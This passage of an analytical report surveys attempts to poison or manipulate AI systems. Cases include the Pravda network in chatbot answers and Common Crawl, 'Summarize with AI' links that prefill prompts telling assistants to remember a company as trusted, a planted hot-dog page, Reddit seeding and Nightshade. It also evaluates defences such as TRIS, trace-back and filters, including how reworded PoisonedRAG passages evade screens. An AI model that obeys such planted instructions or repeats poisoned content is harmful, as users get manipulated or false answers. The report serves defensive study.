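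But wording can't explain the whole gap. One of NewsGuard's examples is a plain question about whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and four of the ten chatbots confirmed that they had. Alyukov and colleagues asked the same question in April, several weeks after NewsGuard's report had publicised the claim as false, which gave the companies time to respond. In an informal retest published in November by an Australian university (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed this claim and one other as false and linked to fact-checkers.

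NewsGuard's 33% figure counts any answer that repeats a claim the network has spread, even if the chatbot got the claim elsewhere. At least 95 of the 151 false answers did not link to the network, although two of the ten chatbots never show sources. NewsGuard also writes that 3.6 million propaganda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but its audit found links to only 92 articles.

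The 5% is an average over chatbots that behaved very differently. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to the network. Copilot provided 28 of the 34 links, all of them in answers to the ten narrower questions. On those questions, it linked to the network in

$$\frac{28}{80}=35\%$$

of its answers, though it rarely endorsed the claims. The sample is also smaller than it looks. The 416 answers come from asking 13 questions 32 times each, and most chatbots gave nearly the same answer every time.

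In 30 of the 34 answers with links, the chatbot did not support the claim. But about a third of those 30 presented the network's story as one account among conflicting reports. This gives a fabrication more credibility than it deserves, an effect that a count of endorsements also misses.

### Gaps in the sources

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover. None of the links appeared in answers about the three well-known claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Nearly all appeared when a question closely matched a story that mainstream media had not reported, so the search had little else to return. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

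This argument seems too strong. Planted text is most likely to succeed where no other sources compete with it, so a successful attempt to poison search results would also show up mainly on obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas someone trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure topics. That is some evidence about the operators' strategy, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps even if its operators don't target them.

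The data-void and poisoning explanations are compatible, because the first describes why a false page reaches the model and the second why somebody wrote it. Alyukov and colleagues do establish that the network's reach was narrow, since a user had to ask about a detail that hardly anyone else had covered. A newspaper or fact-checker that covers such a claim can therefore weaken the attack without any change to the chatbot.

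Neither audit gives much evidence about what the chatbots were trained on. Most of them could search the web, and a link to a Pravda article shows only that the system retrieved it. The researchers can't rule out that Gemini's false answers came from its training data or were hallucinated.

### Pravda pages in the training archive

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, looks at training data directly. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

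Pages that reach the archive must still pass filters before a model is trained on them. In the test by Graf and colleagues, 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed, and at that rate roughly 2,900 of the 40,000 pages would survive. The true number could be quite different, because the pages are all in English, which helps them pass, and many may be near-copies of one another, which a developer would remove. The 250-document experiment, which DFRLab cites as a sign of how little poison is enough, trained models to produce gibberish after a rare tag, so it is a poor guide to how many articles it takes to change a model's answers about Ukraine.

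The researchers then tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. They gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The "base" version has had no chat training, so it simply continues the text. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared, so they had to use older material:

- The model reproduced an article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article promoted the false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.
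- It did not reproduce any articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It did not reproduce articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spreads Chinese state media. Those pages load their text by script, so the archive had stored empty shells, just as it stores empty advertising slots.
- It did reproduce a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster and the phone numbers of companies that had paid for press releases on Glassbridge sites.

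The RT result is good evidence that the article was in Meta's training data, perhaps through copies on other sites, but it does not show that the article changed the model's answers. A model can reproduce a false article and still label it false when asked, and DFRLab did not compare the model with one trained without the article. RT also publishes openly for human readers, so the article's presence does not show that anyone was trying to poison a model. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is a fair description of the data's contents, but it goes too far if it means that the model was successfully manipulated.

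The negative results are just as hard to interpret. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Reliable Russian News could have been in that data even if the models cannot reproduce it.

The network's claims can also spread through sites that link to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found its domains among the sources of Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical report on an open model for European languages, describes removing the network's sites, along with other domains under EU sanctions, before training. Blocking those domains would not remove a claim that an editor has copied into Wikipedia.

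### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, published in February 2026, describes companies that try to promote what they sell by getting their names into the memory of website visitors' AI assistants. The button appears to offer a summary of the page, but it opens an assistant with a prefilled prompt that also asks it to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company in later conversations on other topics.

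Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were genuine businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts were designed to make the assistant store whole paragraphs of advertising. Free tools generate the buttons, so a site owner needs no technical skill to add them.

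This attack places the instruction in the box where the user types, whereas indirect prompt injection places it in a document. The assistant therefore has good reason to treat the instruction as the user's own request, and even a perfect separation between instructions and retrieved data would not stop the attack. The assistant could ask for confirmation before saving a note, or refuse to save anything from a prompt that came with a link.

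The attempts are well documented, since the prompts show what their writers wanted, but it is unclear whether they worked. An attempt works only if someone clicks the button, the assistant saves the note, and the note changes a later answer. Microsoft does not report how often any of this happened, and says it could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks of this type in Copilot. It describes the technique as widespread, but it is hard to judge how common it is from 50 prompts without knowing how many links were examined.

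### A hot-dog champion within a day

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested a different commercial trick. A search consultant had told him that companies could change chatbots' answers just by publishing a page that ranked them first. Germain wrote an article on his personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, put himself at the top and invented a South Dakota contest as evidence. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating his claims, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

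The experiment had no control, but it hardly needed one, because the contest did not exist and nobody else had written about it. The page changed answers within a day, so the claim almost certainly came through web search, since training and releasing a new model takes far longer. Gizmodo confuses web search with training when it suggests that companies are feeding such pages into their models without vetting.

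Germain had created a data void and filled it himself, which made the test as easy as possible. That advantage disappeared quickly. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival page that put her in first place, but the chatbot she tried still named Germain. He thinks this was because the BBC's article and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though they called it false. When Gizmodo checked, Google's AI summary said that no technology journalists were known for competitive eating, and ChatGPT called the story fake when pressed for real data.

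The serious cases in his reporting are harder to assess. One cannabis company got an AI answer to describe its products as free from side effects. Answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and about companies that sell gold for retirement accounts came from press releases. In each case commercial text reached users as advice, but a company that publishes a boastful press release may be aiming mainly at customers or search rankings rather than chatbots.

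Google has since changed its spam policy to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, the company says this only clarifies rules it already enforced.

### Promotion disguised as discussion

On Reddit, a seller can pose as a customer, whereas a company's own website shows who is speaking. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, replaced separate posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy with weekly threads. Koebler reported that the moderators said sellers were using the forum to influence AI search, but they also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts.

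PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports how moderators describe the manipulation. An account posts a broad question that everyone has an opinion on, such as whether vitamin D is worth taking. The thread attracts many real replies, which makes it more likely to appear in AI answers. Other accounts then mention a brand where it fits the discussion. The accounts have months of harmless posts, and some belong to real people whom the brand pays.

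This is close to the attack that Zhang and colleagues emulated with invented supplements, except that these sellers help create the popular thread instead of looking for one. The moderators' account is credible, and marketing firms openly advertise such services. One firm promises "an army of agents" to publish blog and Reddit posts. But the moderators identify these campaigns mostly by recognising patterns, and one moderator worried about punishing innocent users. Nobody has published a comparison of AI answers with and without the planted comments.

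Reddit licenses its content to Google and OpenAI, so a comment could influence a model through search or later training. The new rule limits new posts but leaves old threads in place. Reddit says its software catches 25,000 spammy posts a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*. That figure counts only the posts Reddit detects, while the moderators worry about campaigns that look like ordinary conversation. TechSpot suggests that hundreds of other subreddits may face the same problem, but gives no examples.

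### Poison as protest

Some people poison data to deter AI companies from training on their work. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which Shan, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released for artists in January 2024. It changes a picture so slightly that people barely notice, but a model trained on it learns the wrong thing.

Suppose that an artist wants to protect a picture $x$ of a dog. Nightshade takes a picture $x_a$ of something else, such as a cat, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

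$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_a)\big)\qquad\text{subject to } |\delta|<p,$$

where $F$ is the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and $p$ limits how visible the change may be. To the model, the altered dog looks like a cat, but its caption still says "dog". After enough such pictures, the model starts drawing cats when someone asks for dogs.

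Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt one subject in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator. So few can work because each subject makes up only a small part of a training set, even one with hundreds of millions of pictures. Altered pictures of dogs, for example, compete only with other pictures of dogs. The damage also spread to related subjects, and attacking many subjects at once made the model's pictures worse in general. But in most of the experiments, researchers continued training an existing model on a much smaller set that they had poisoned themselves. They did not show that enough of artists' uploads would reach a company's training set, or that the uploads would still work after the company's filtering.

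In 2025, Foerster, Sadeghi and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that learns from examples to recognise and remove the hidden changes. It detected pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. A company could use such a tool to clean the pictures and train on them anyway, or to find them and leave them out, as many of the artists want. Nightshade's creators say they aim to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to use, not to break models, and running a detector on every picture adds at least a little to the cost.

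Protesters have also used text against AI crawlers. Programs such as Nepenthes, released in 2025, trap crawlers in an endless series of linked pages full of meaningless sentences. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign by anonymous people who said they worked in the AI industry. The campaign asks site owners to add links that lead crawlers to code with subtle mistakes. The organisers said the 250-document experiment had inspired them.

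That experiment gives them less support than they might hope. It used gibberish after a rare tag, which little other training text would contradict, whereas a model trained on faulty code is also trained on a huge amount of working code for the same tasks. Filters that remove badly written pages may also remove the meaningless sentences from a crawler trap. A site owner can see from their logs that a crawler fetched the bad text, but not whether anyone trained on it.

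### Did any of this change a model's weights?

The cases differ most in the last column here:

| Case | Who acted | Where they wrote | Route to the system | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Twitter users, in a coordinated effort | Conversations with the bot | Learning from chats, and a repeat function | Strong, but the part due to learning is unknown |
| Gmail | Spammers, according to Google | Reports that spam was legitimate | Training | Attempts only |
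| VirusTotal | Unknown | Uploaded files | Possible training data for scanners | Wrong labels; no damaged scanner shown |
| Pravda network | TigerWeb, according to Viginum; its aim is inferred | Its own websites | Retrieval; training possible | Moderate for retrieval on narrow questions, none for training |
| Memory links | 31 businesses | Prompts inside links | Assistant memory | Attempts only |
| Hot-dog page | A reporter, by his own account | His own website | Retrieval | Strong |
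| r/biohackers | Sellers, according to moderators | Reddit threads | Retrieval or training | No measured effect |
| Nightshade | Artists | Their own pictures | Training | Strong in the researchers' models, none in a commercial one |
| Poison Fountain | Anonymous campaigners | Pages for crawlers | Training | No measured effect |

Apart from Tay, none of these cases shows that outsiders deliberately changed the weights of a commercial generative model. Two episodes described earlier don't show this either. User ratings probably helped make ChatGPT more flattering in 2025, but no attacker was involved. EchoLeak was a retrieval flaw that researchers discovered and demonstrated.

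This is not very reassuring, because backdoors and planted preferences are hard to spot, and a user who notices one will probably assume it is an ordinary error. When a chatbot has web search, a false answer could come from the search results or the model's weights, and the user often can't tell which.

Outsiders also lack the data and models they would need for a proper investigation. Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so nobody else can search it for a suspicious text or train a second model without that text. DFRLab could search an open archive but had to guess what Meta had taken from it. It also had to use an old base model, because companies rarely offer the untuned versions of their newest systems. A developer that finds poisoned text in its own data can remove it without telling anyone, and has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

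The absence of reports is some evidence against large, crude effects. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days, and they would presumably notice if a popular chatbot began to insist on a famous piece of propaganda in ordinary conversation. But the lack of reports is very little evidence against a false claim on a subject few people ask about.

Most of the Pravda pages in Common Crawl were added during 2025, too late for the model DFRLab tested. A better test would take a newer open model, turn off web search, and ask about false stories that only the Pravda network had published before the model's training cutoff. If the developer had also published the training data, researchers could train a smaller model with and without those pages to check whether the answers depended on them.

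## What tests of defences show

Defenders can act before training, when they choose which feedback to train on, when a system retrieves text, or after somebody notices a bad answer. Most tests have measured retrieval defences, probably because they cost less to test. Researchers can test a retrieval defence on an existing model, while a fair test of a pretraining defence requires training new ones.

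### Keeping poison out of pretraining

When a dataset is a list of web addresses, published hashes protect it only if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of face photographs, came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Checking perceptual hashes, which tolerate resizing and similar edits, would discard fewer good pictures, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

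For Wikipedia snapshots, the proposed defence is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot time an edit. If editors take $\Delta$ hours on average to undo vandalism and the copying takes $T$ hours, the share of articles protected is roughly

$$1-\frac{\Delta}{T}.$$

With 2.5 hours for editors and 24 hours for copying, this comes to about 90%. The figure is a calculation that assumes the attacker does not restore the edit after an editor removes it.

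Provenance records help once a developer learns that a particular account or site has planted text, because they show which documents to remove and which models were trained on them. They do not keep poison out by themselves. A company can keep such records for its own files fairly easily, but for a comment on somebody else's website, the record may show only that an unknown person posted it before a certain date. Knowing who wrote a text also does not establish whether it is true.

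Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the way developers process web pages. All three are untested.

One defence is to separate comments from the rest of the page, then either delete them or filter them by their own quality and age. This addresses a weakness of current filters, which mostly judge the whole page. Deleting comments would remove little from a news site but almost everything from a forum thread. The developer also has to recognise the comment section, which is harder on sites with custom software.

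Another proposal is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By the earlier estimate, about 4% of comments posted on suitable pages reach the training set. If a developer included such pages half as often as others, the rate would fall to 2%, and an attacker who wanted 250 inclusions would have to post about 12,500 comments instead of 6,300, which is hardly a serious obstacle for a bot. Including the pages a tenth as often would raise the number to 63,000, but would also discard nine tenths of the honest text on them. The attacker could also move to sites that require an account.

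The remaining proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Honest comments are also new at first, so this would flag every active discussion. A developer might do better to accept only comments that are still on the page in a later crawl, which would give moderators time to delete the bad ones. The developer would still accept an attacker's comments if nobody had deleted them by then.

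Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and looking for repetitive comments. WordPress runs most of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so changing its default settings could have an unusually large effect. This proposal has not been tested either.

They tested only one pipeline defence, rewriting pages with a language model, which removed most artificial triggers but kept about two thirds of the planted brand claims. Later instruction tuning, which was not designed as a defence, also weakened planted preferences.

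### Screening votes and corrections

Providers that train on user feedback could limit how much each account contributes, require agreement between independent users, hold back prompts that dictate their own answer, and compare the model before and after each update. Hillel and colleagues planted false claims using only prompts and votes, but they did not test these defences, so any argument for them has to be based on how the attack works.

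A limit on ratings per account is the easiest defence to apply and probably the weakest. The standard attack used 200 poisoned ratings. If each account could contribute five ratings to a round of training, the attacker would need 40 accounts, which is not many for someone who can register them automatically.

Checking whether users' ratings agree fails when the subject is obscure. Only the attacker asks about an invented animal, so all the ratings agree. A provider could ignore ratings on a subject until, say, 20 unconnected people had rated answers about it. This would make the attack harder, but it would also discard honest feedback on rare questions, and the provider would have to work out which accounts belong to different people.

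Setting aside prompts that contain their own answers looks more promising. In the coin-flip attack, the prompt includes the false statement that the attacker hopes to upvote. A provider can measure how much of a rated answer already appears in its prompt and set aside the cases with high overlap. This would also exclude some honest requests, such as one to fix the typos in a paragraph.

Searching for phrases about coins would not be enough, because Hillel and colleagues also used random numbers and games. A mixture of framings worked about 2.5% better than a single one when the model answered open questions. Comparing the two texts avoids the need to search for particular phrases, but it could still miss insecure code, where the planted flaw may be one setting in a long and otherwise ordinary program.

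Such a filter can be useful even if it is imperfect, because an attacker who cannot supply the false answer in the prompt seldom gets a response containing it to upvote.

Comparing the model before and after an update can catch poison that the other measures miss, but only if the comparison includes the right questions. Suppose that an update has changed the answers to a fraction $q$ of all questions. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen questions include at least one of them is

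$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is one in 100,000, 10,000 questions give only a 9.5% chance. A provider would do better to take the questions from the feedback. It could group the new ratings by subject, ask both versions of the model about each subject and have someone read the answers that changed.

General benchmarks are a poor way to detect poisoning. After Hillel and colleagues taught a model falsehoods by writing them directly into the feedback data, its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

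Researchers have tested two other defences. Training on the request as well as the reply more than halved PoisonForge's success rate. Corrective examples nearly removed Souly's German backdoor, but a developer can write such examples only after finding out what the backdoor does. Neither result shows how well a commercial provider's own screening works, and providers rarely publish tests of it.

### Blocking forums

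A research agent that never reads forums cannot pick up a comment from one. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM, one of the three open agents they had attacked. They blocked the eight platforms in their count of user-generated pages, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions with and without the block. These are the averages per report:

| | No block | Forums and wikis blocked |
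|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Entries in the agent's notes | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The agent did not search for replacements and simply worked with fewer sources. Its quality score fell by only 0.04 points.

That makes blocking look almost harmless, yet Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that it degrades the reports. They argue that their measurements miss much of the loss. A language model scored the reports on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and these scores depend mainly on how well the agent's own model writes. A fluent report can score well even if it lacks a customer's advice on which menu option reaches a human at the phone company. This objection is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the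 loss unknown. Researchers could measure it by asking people to act on reports produced with and without blocking, then comparing how many complete a task such as cancelling a contract.

The result may also differ for other agents. OmniThink retrieves only 5.9 pages per question, so it has less to fall back on.

Blocking a fixed list of sites misses ordinary websites and smaller forums, such as a company's own customer board. A list of blocked forums would not have stopped the hot-dog hoax, which was on a reporter's personal site, or the Pravda network, which runs its own domains.

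### Looking for text that reads oddly

A less drastic defence keeps the forums and removes suspicious passages. Some attacks on document stores use a program to search for strings that a retriever will rank highly, and these strings are often garbled. A perplexity filter can catch them because a language model assigns them low probability.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works on planted recommendations. They took 300 snippets from user-generated pages with planted text added and 300 genuine ones of matching length. They scored each snippet on its perplexity under GPT-2, a small older model, and on the average rank of its words in GPT-2's predictions. They also scored it with Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text that compares the predictions of two models.

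The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple meaning. Pick one planted snippet and one genuine snippet at random, and let $s$ be the detector's suspicion score. Then, ignoring ties,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr\big[s(\text{planted})>s(\text{genuine})\big].$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and a coin flip scores 0.5. The three methods scored 0.675, 0.615 and 0.650.

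Even these weak scores require a filter that removes text with low perplexity, the reverse of normal practice. A language model had written the planted snippets, and they were more fluent than the real posts. A normal filter, which removes text with high perplexity, would remove real people's clumsy sentences and keep the advertisement. Its AUROC would be $1-0.675=0.325$, which is worse than chance.

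A defender could instead remove the most predictable text, which has the lowest perplexity. If both sets of perplexity scores follow bell curves, the published averages and spreads imply that a threshold that catches half the planted snippets would also discard roughly 31% of the genuine ones. An attacker could probably evade this filter anyway by adding a few mistakes.

A language model could also judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many model calls this would add but did not report how much planted text it would catch. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11%, and checking every page would add 33–61%. A small dedicated classifier would need less computation per call. However, no labelled collection of planted and genuine posts exists to train it on, and attackers could change their style after its release. It might also remove honest posts for naming a product,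 which is often what the user asked about.

### Checking the finished report

If planted text gets through, a defender might still hope to notice something odd in the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully manipulated report with the clean report on the same question. They also compared clean reports on different questions within the same topic. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, these were the average similarities:

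| Agent | Manipulated and clean report, same question | Two clean reports, different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

One study concludes that output filtering is ineffective, since a manipulated report resembles its clean counterpart more than clean reports resemble each other. But this compares reports on the same question with reports on different questions, and reports on the same question should be more alike whether or not anyone has poisoned one. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two clean runs of the same question, which the study does not give.

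The practical conclusion is probably still right for this kind of check. The attack adds a sentence or two and leaves the rest of the report unchanged, so it has little effect on a measure of overall similarity. Defenders also do not normally have a clean copy to compare the report with.

A narrower check might do better. The agent could search separately for each product and business it recommends. An invented restaurant would have no address or reviews. This would catch the fictional names in the experiments, but not a real company with a bad product.

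### Screening passages from a document store

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a screen that sits between a document store and the language model. It combines three filters:

- The cluster filter converts the retrieved passages into vectors with a second embedding model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- The overlap filter compares the words of the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and drops the passage if they are nearly the same.
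- The consistency check has a language model answer the question from memory and then judge each passage against that answer. It drops passages that strongly contradict the answer, unless they show evidence of a genuine update.

For the overlap filter, one of the measures is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens in the question and in the opening of the passage. A value above 0.8 counts as suspicious. By default, the system runs the cluster and overlap filters on every question and adds the slower consistency check only when those two disagree.

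The researchers attacked the system with PoisonedRAG, planting five passages for each of 100 questions from three collections. They compared their screen with TrustRAG, which ranks passages by a trust score, and RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and combines the answers. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, followed by the share of questions that the system answered correctly:

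| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | – / 76% | – / 74% | – / 82% |
| No defence | 67% / 33% | 87% / 13% | 64% / 32% |
| TRIS | 3% / 74% | 14% / 58% | 4% / 76% |
| TrustRAG | 2% / 74% | 11% / 57% | 20% / 60% |
| RobustRAG | 2% / 63% | 1% / 5% | 5% / 76% |

These are large improvements, and the delay is small. The cluster and overlap filters together take about 12 thousandths of a second.

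The table's ranking of the three defences should be read with caution, because RobustRAG's 5% on HotpotQA came from only one setting. In a test of 30 questions with another setting, RobustRAG answered 66.7% correctly and the attack succeeded 3.3% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues therefore claim only that TRIS takes less computation than a well-tuned RobustRAG, not that it is better. RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question.

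Most of the benefit in the standard test comes from the overlap filter, which works because PoisonedRAG's passages begin with the question itself and real passages rarely do. On Natural Questions, this filter alone cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 4%. The cluster filter alone left it at 33%, and the consistency check alone left it at 68%.

An attacker can get round the overlap filter by rewording the question at the start of the passage. When the researchers tested this, an average of 4.97 out of five reworded passages were still among the 50 the system fetched. With the cluster and overlap filters on, the attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions items, about ten times the rate for the original wording. Running the consistency check on every question cut the attack's success rate to 15% and raised correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

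The consistency check is also limited for private data because it relies on what the model already knows. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it could not judge any passage and let them all through. The other two filters caught all the planted passages, but these had not been reworded to avoid the filters. A company's payment terms or bank details are also outside the model's knowledge, so the check would help little with questions about them, and the company would have to rely on the two filters that rewording weakens.

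Attackers could also exploit the exception for genuine updates. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG present the false answer as newer information. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test either attack, and it is hard to see how the check would distinguish a false update from a real correction.

The screen's effectiveness also depends on how many passages the system retrieves. The main test used 50 per question, but many systems retrieve between 3 and 10. With five, the attack succeeded 85–93% of the time despite the screen, because there were too few passages for the clustering to work. With ten or more, the success rate stayed at 3–4%.

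Adding filters can also make attacks more likely to succeed. Running all three filters on every question raised the success rate of the standard attack from 3% to 9% on Natural Questions and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. The consistency check sometimes removed correct passages because their wording differed from the model's own answer, which left fewer correct passages to counter the poisoned ones.

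All these figures come from samples of 100 questions or fewer, so a measured rate of 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 8%. Most of the figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model.

### Why a good detector can be useless

A detector's accuracy on a test with equal numbers of poisoned and clean documents is a poor guide to how it will perform on a real document store, where almost every document is clean. Suppose a company has a million documents, of which 100 are poisoned. A detector that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 90 poisoned documents and about 50,000 clean ones.

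It correctly flags 90 documents. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean ones, or 49,995. The chance that a flagged document is really poisoned is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.0001}{0.9\times 0.0001+0.05\times 0.9999}\approx 0.0018,$$

or about 1 in 556. At a minute per document, someone would need 835 hours to read everything the detector had flagged. Deleting it all unread would remove a twentieth of the company's documents. Ten poisoned ones would remain in either case, and one can be enough to change an answer.

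A more sensitive detector would barely help, because nearly all the flagged documents are false alarms. Even if it caught all 100 poisoned documents, only about 1 in 501 flagged documents would be poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%.

The same detector is more useful where poison is more common. Suppose a user reports a wrong answer that the system based on ten passages, one of them poisoned. On average, the detector will flag 0.9 poisoned passages and 0.45 clean ones, so two out of three flags will be correct.

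### Tracing a bad answer to its source

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method that works only after someone has reported a bad answer. It tries to find the words that caused the answer, so that a company can remove a false sentence without deleting the whole document.

The system has to keep a log of each question, the passages the model received and the answer it gave. When someone flags an answer, the tracing program proceeds in steps:

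1. It looks for the wrong answer in the passages, hides the matching words and runs the model again. If the wrong answer disappears, the search can stop there.
2. Otherwise, it hides up to five passages in turn and chooses the one whose removal weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Within that passage, it does the same with up to five sentences and then up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. It narrows the best phrase down further, checking that the wrong answer still goes away when the remaining words are hidden.

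If the wrong answer persists, perhaps because several passages support it, the program repeats the process, up to three times in total. The program doesn't need access to the model's weights.

Cui and Liu tested it on two collections with five attacks and six language models. They compared the characters the program marked with the characters of the actual poison and combined two measures into one score:

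$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of marked characters that were poison, and $R$ is the share of the poison that the program marked. A perfect match scores 1. The program's average scores across the models ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS-MARCO. Older methods mostly scored below 0.35, but they mark whole passages, so they are bound to score badly on a test of exact characters. When Cui and Liu adapted these methods to mark shorter stretches of text, they scored much higher, but still below the new program.

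The high scores depend partly on the kind of poison. Where possible, the program reports where a passage states the wrong answer. This is a good guide when the poison makes a plain false claim, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It would probably help much less when a passage nudges the model towards a bad opinion without stating it, or when several passages cause the harm together. Cui and Liu acknowledge both limitations.

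They also replayed each case with the original set of passages. In a live system, deleting a sentence may change which passages the retriever selects next time, and a second poisoned passage could replace the first. The company should therefore ask the question again after the repair, preferably in several wordings.

In the tests, GPT-5-mini gave a traceable poisoned answer in 3–10% of cases, while Gemma, an open model with 7 billion weights, did so in 86–95% of cases on Natural Questions. GPT-5-mini usually declined to answer. This is safer than repeating a falsehood, but an attacker who only wants to stop people from getting an answer would still succeed.

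Tracing depends on someone noticing that the answer is wrong. A user who receives a plausible but false account number has no reason to report it until the money is gone.

### Limiting what poison can do

No filter catches everything, so a system also needs limits on what happens when poisoned text gets through. The case for these limits is based on how the attacks work, and how well the limits work depends heavily on how a company sets them up.

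Labelling sources by trust is the mildest measure. An assistant can mark a passage as coming from an outside email and show the label beside its answer, so the user knows to check. Relying on the model to act on the label is less safe, because the model receives the label and the email as one sequence of tokens.

With separate stores, ordinary software controls which documents the assistant can search. If the assistant answers the accounts department's questions about bank details by searching only records that the department's own staff maintain, a supplier's email cannot provide the answer, however persuasive it is. However, the assistant misses anything useful in the other store. The separation also fails if an employee copies the supplier's document into the trusted store, so a company needs a rule about who may move files and what they must check first.

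Restricting an assistant's actions defends mainly against injected instructions. Once the assistant has read outside text, the surrounding software can stop it from sending data out, running commands or saving notes until the user approves. This would have blocked EchoLeak if the restriction had covered the image link meant to carry the data out. It would also make it harder for a web page to write to an assistant's memory.

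The restriction causes considerable inconvenience because much of an assistant's work involves outside text. If the assistant asks for permission dozens of times a day, people may start to approve everything. The restriction also doesn't prevent false statements in the assistant's answers, which users may act on.

Rollback limits how long the damage lasts. OpenAI could undo the update that made ChatGPT flatter users in about a day because it still had the previous model. A company can also keep dated copies of its document index and its assistants' notes. Restoring an old copy of the notes removes both the poisoned notes added since and any notes an assistant based on them. The company has to keep its copies for longer than poison usually goes unnoticed, or every copy will contain it. A rollback also loses legitimate changes made since the copy, unless provenance records let the company restore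 them separately.

### What governments expect

The main official advice is *AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance that the NSA published in 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that organisations obtain data from reliable sources, record its provenance, verify it with hashes and use digital signatures to authenticate later changes. It also recommends that they control access to data and check datasets for malicious or inaccurate material before using them.

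Much of this advice protects data from tampering after collection. A hash can show that a forum thread hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not whether it was already poisoned. Only the recommendation to check the content beforehand applies to user-generated text, and it is the hardest to follow because the tested filters performed poorly on fluent or reworded poison.

The EU's AI Act makes some of these expectations law for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Article 15(5) requires such systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning). The article does not specify a success rate that defences must achieve or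 a test they must pass.

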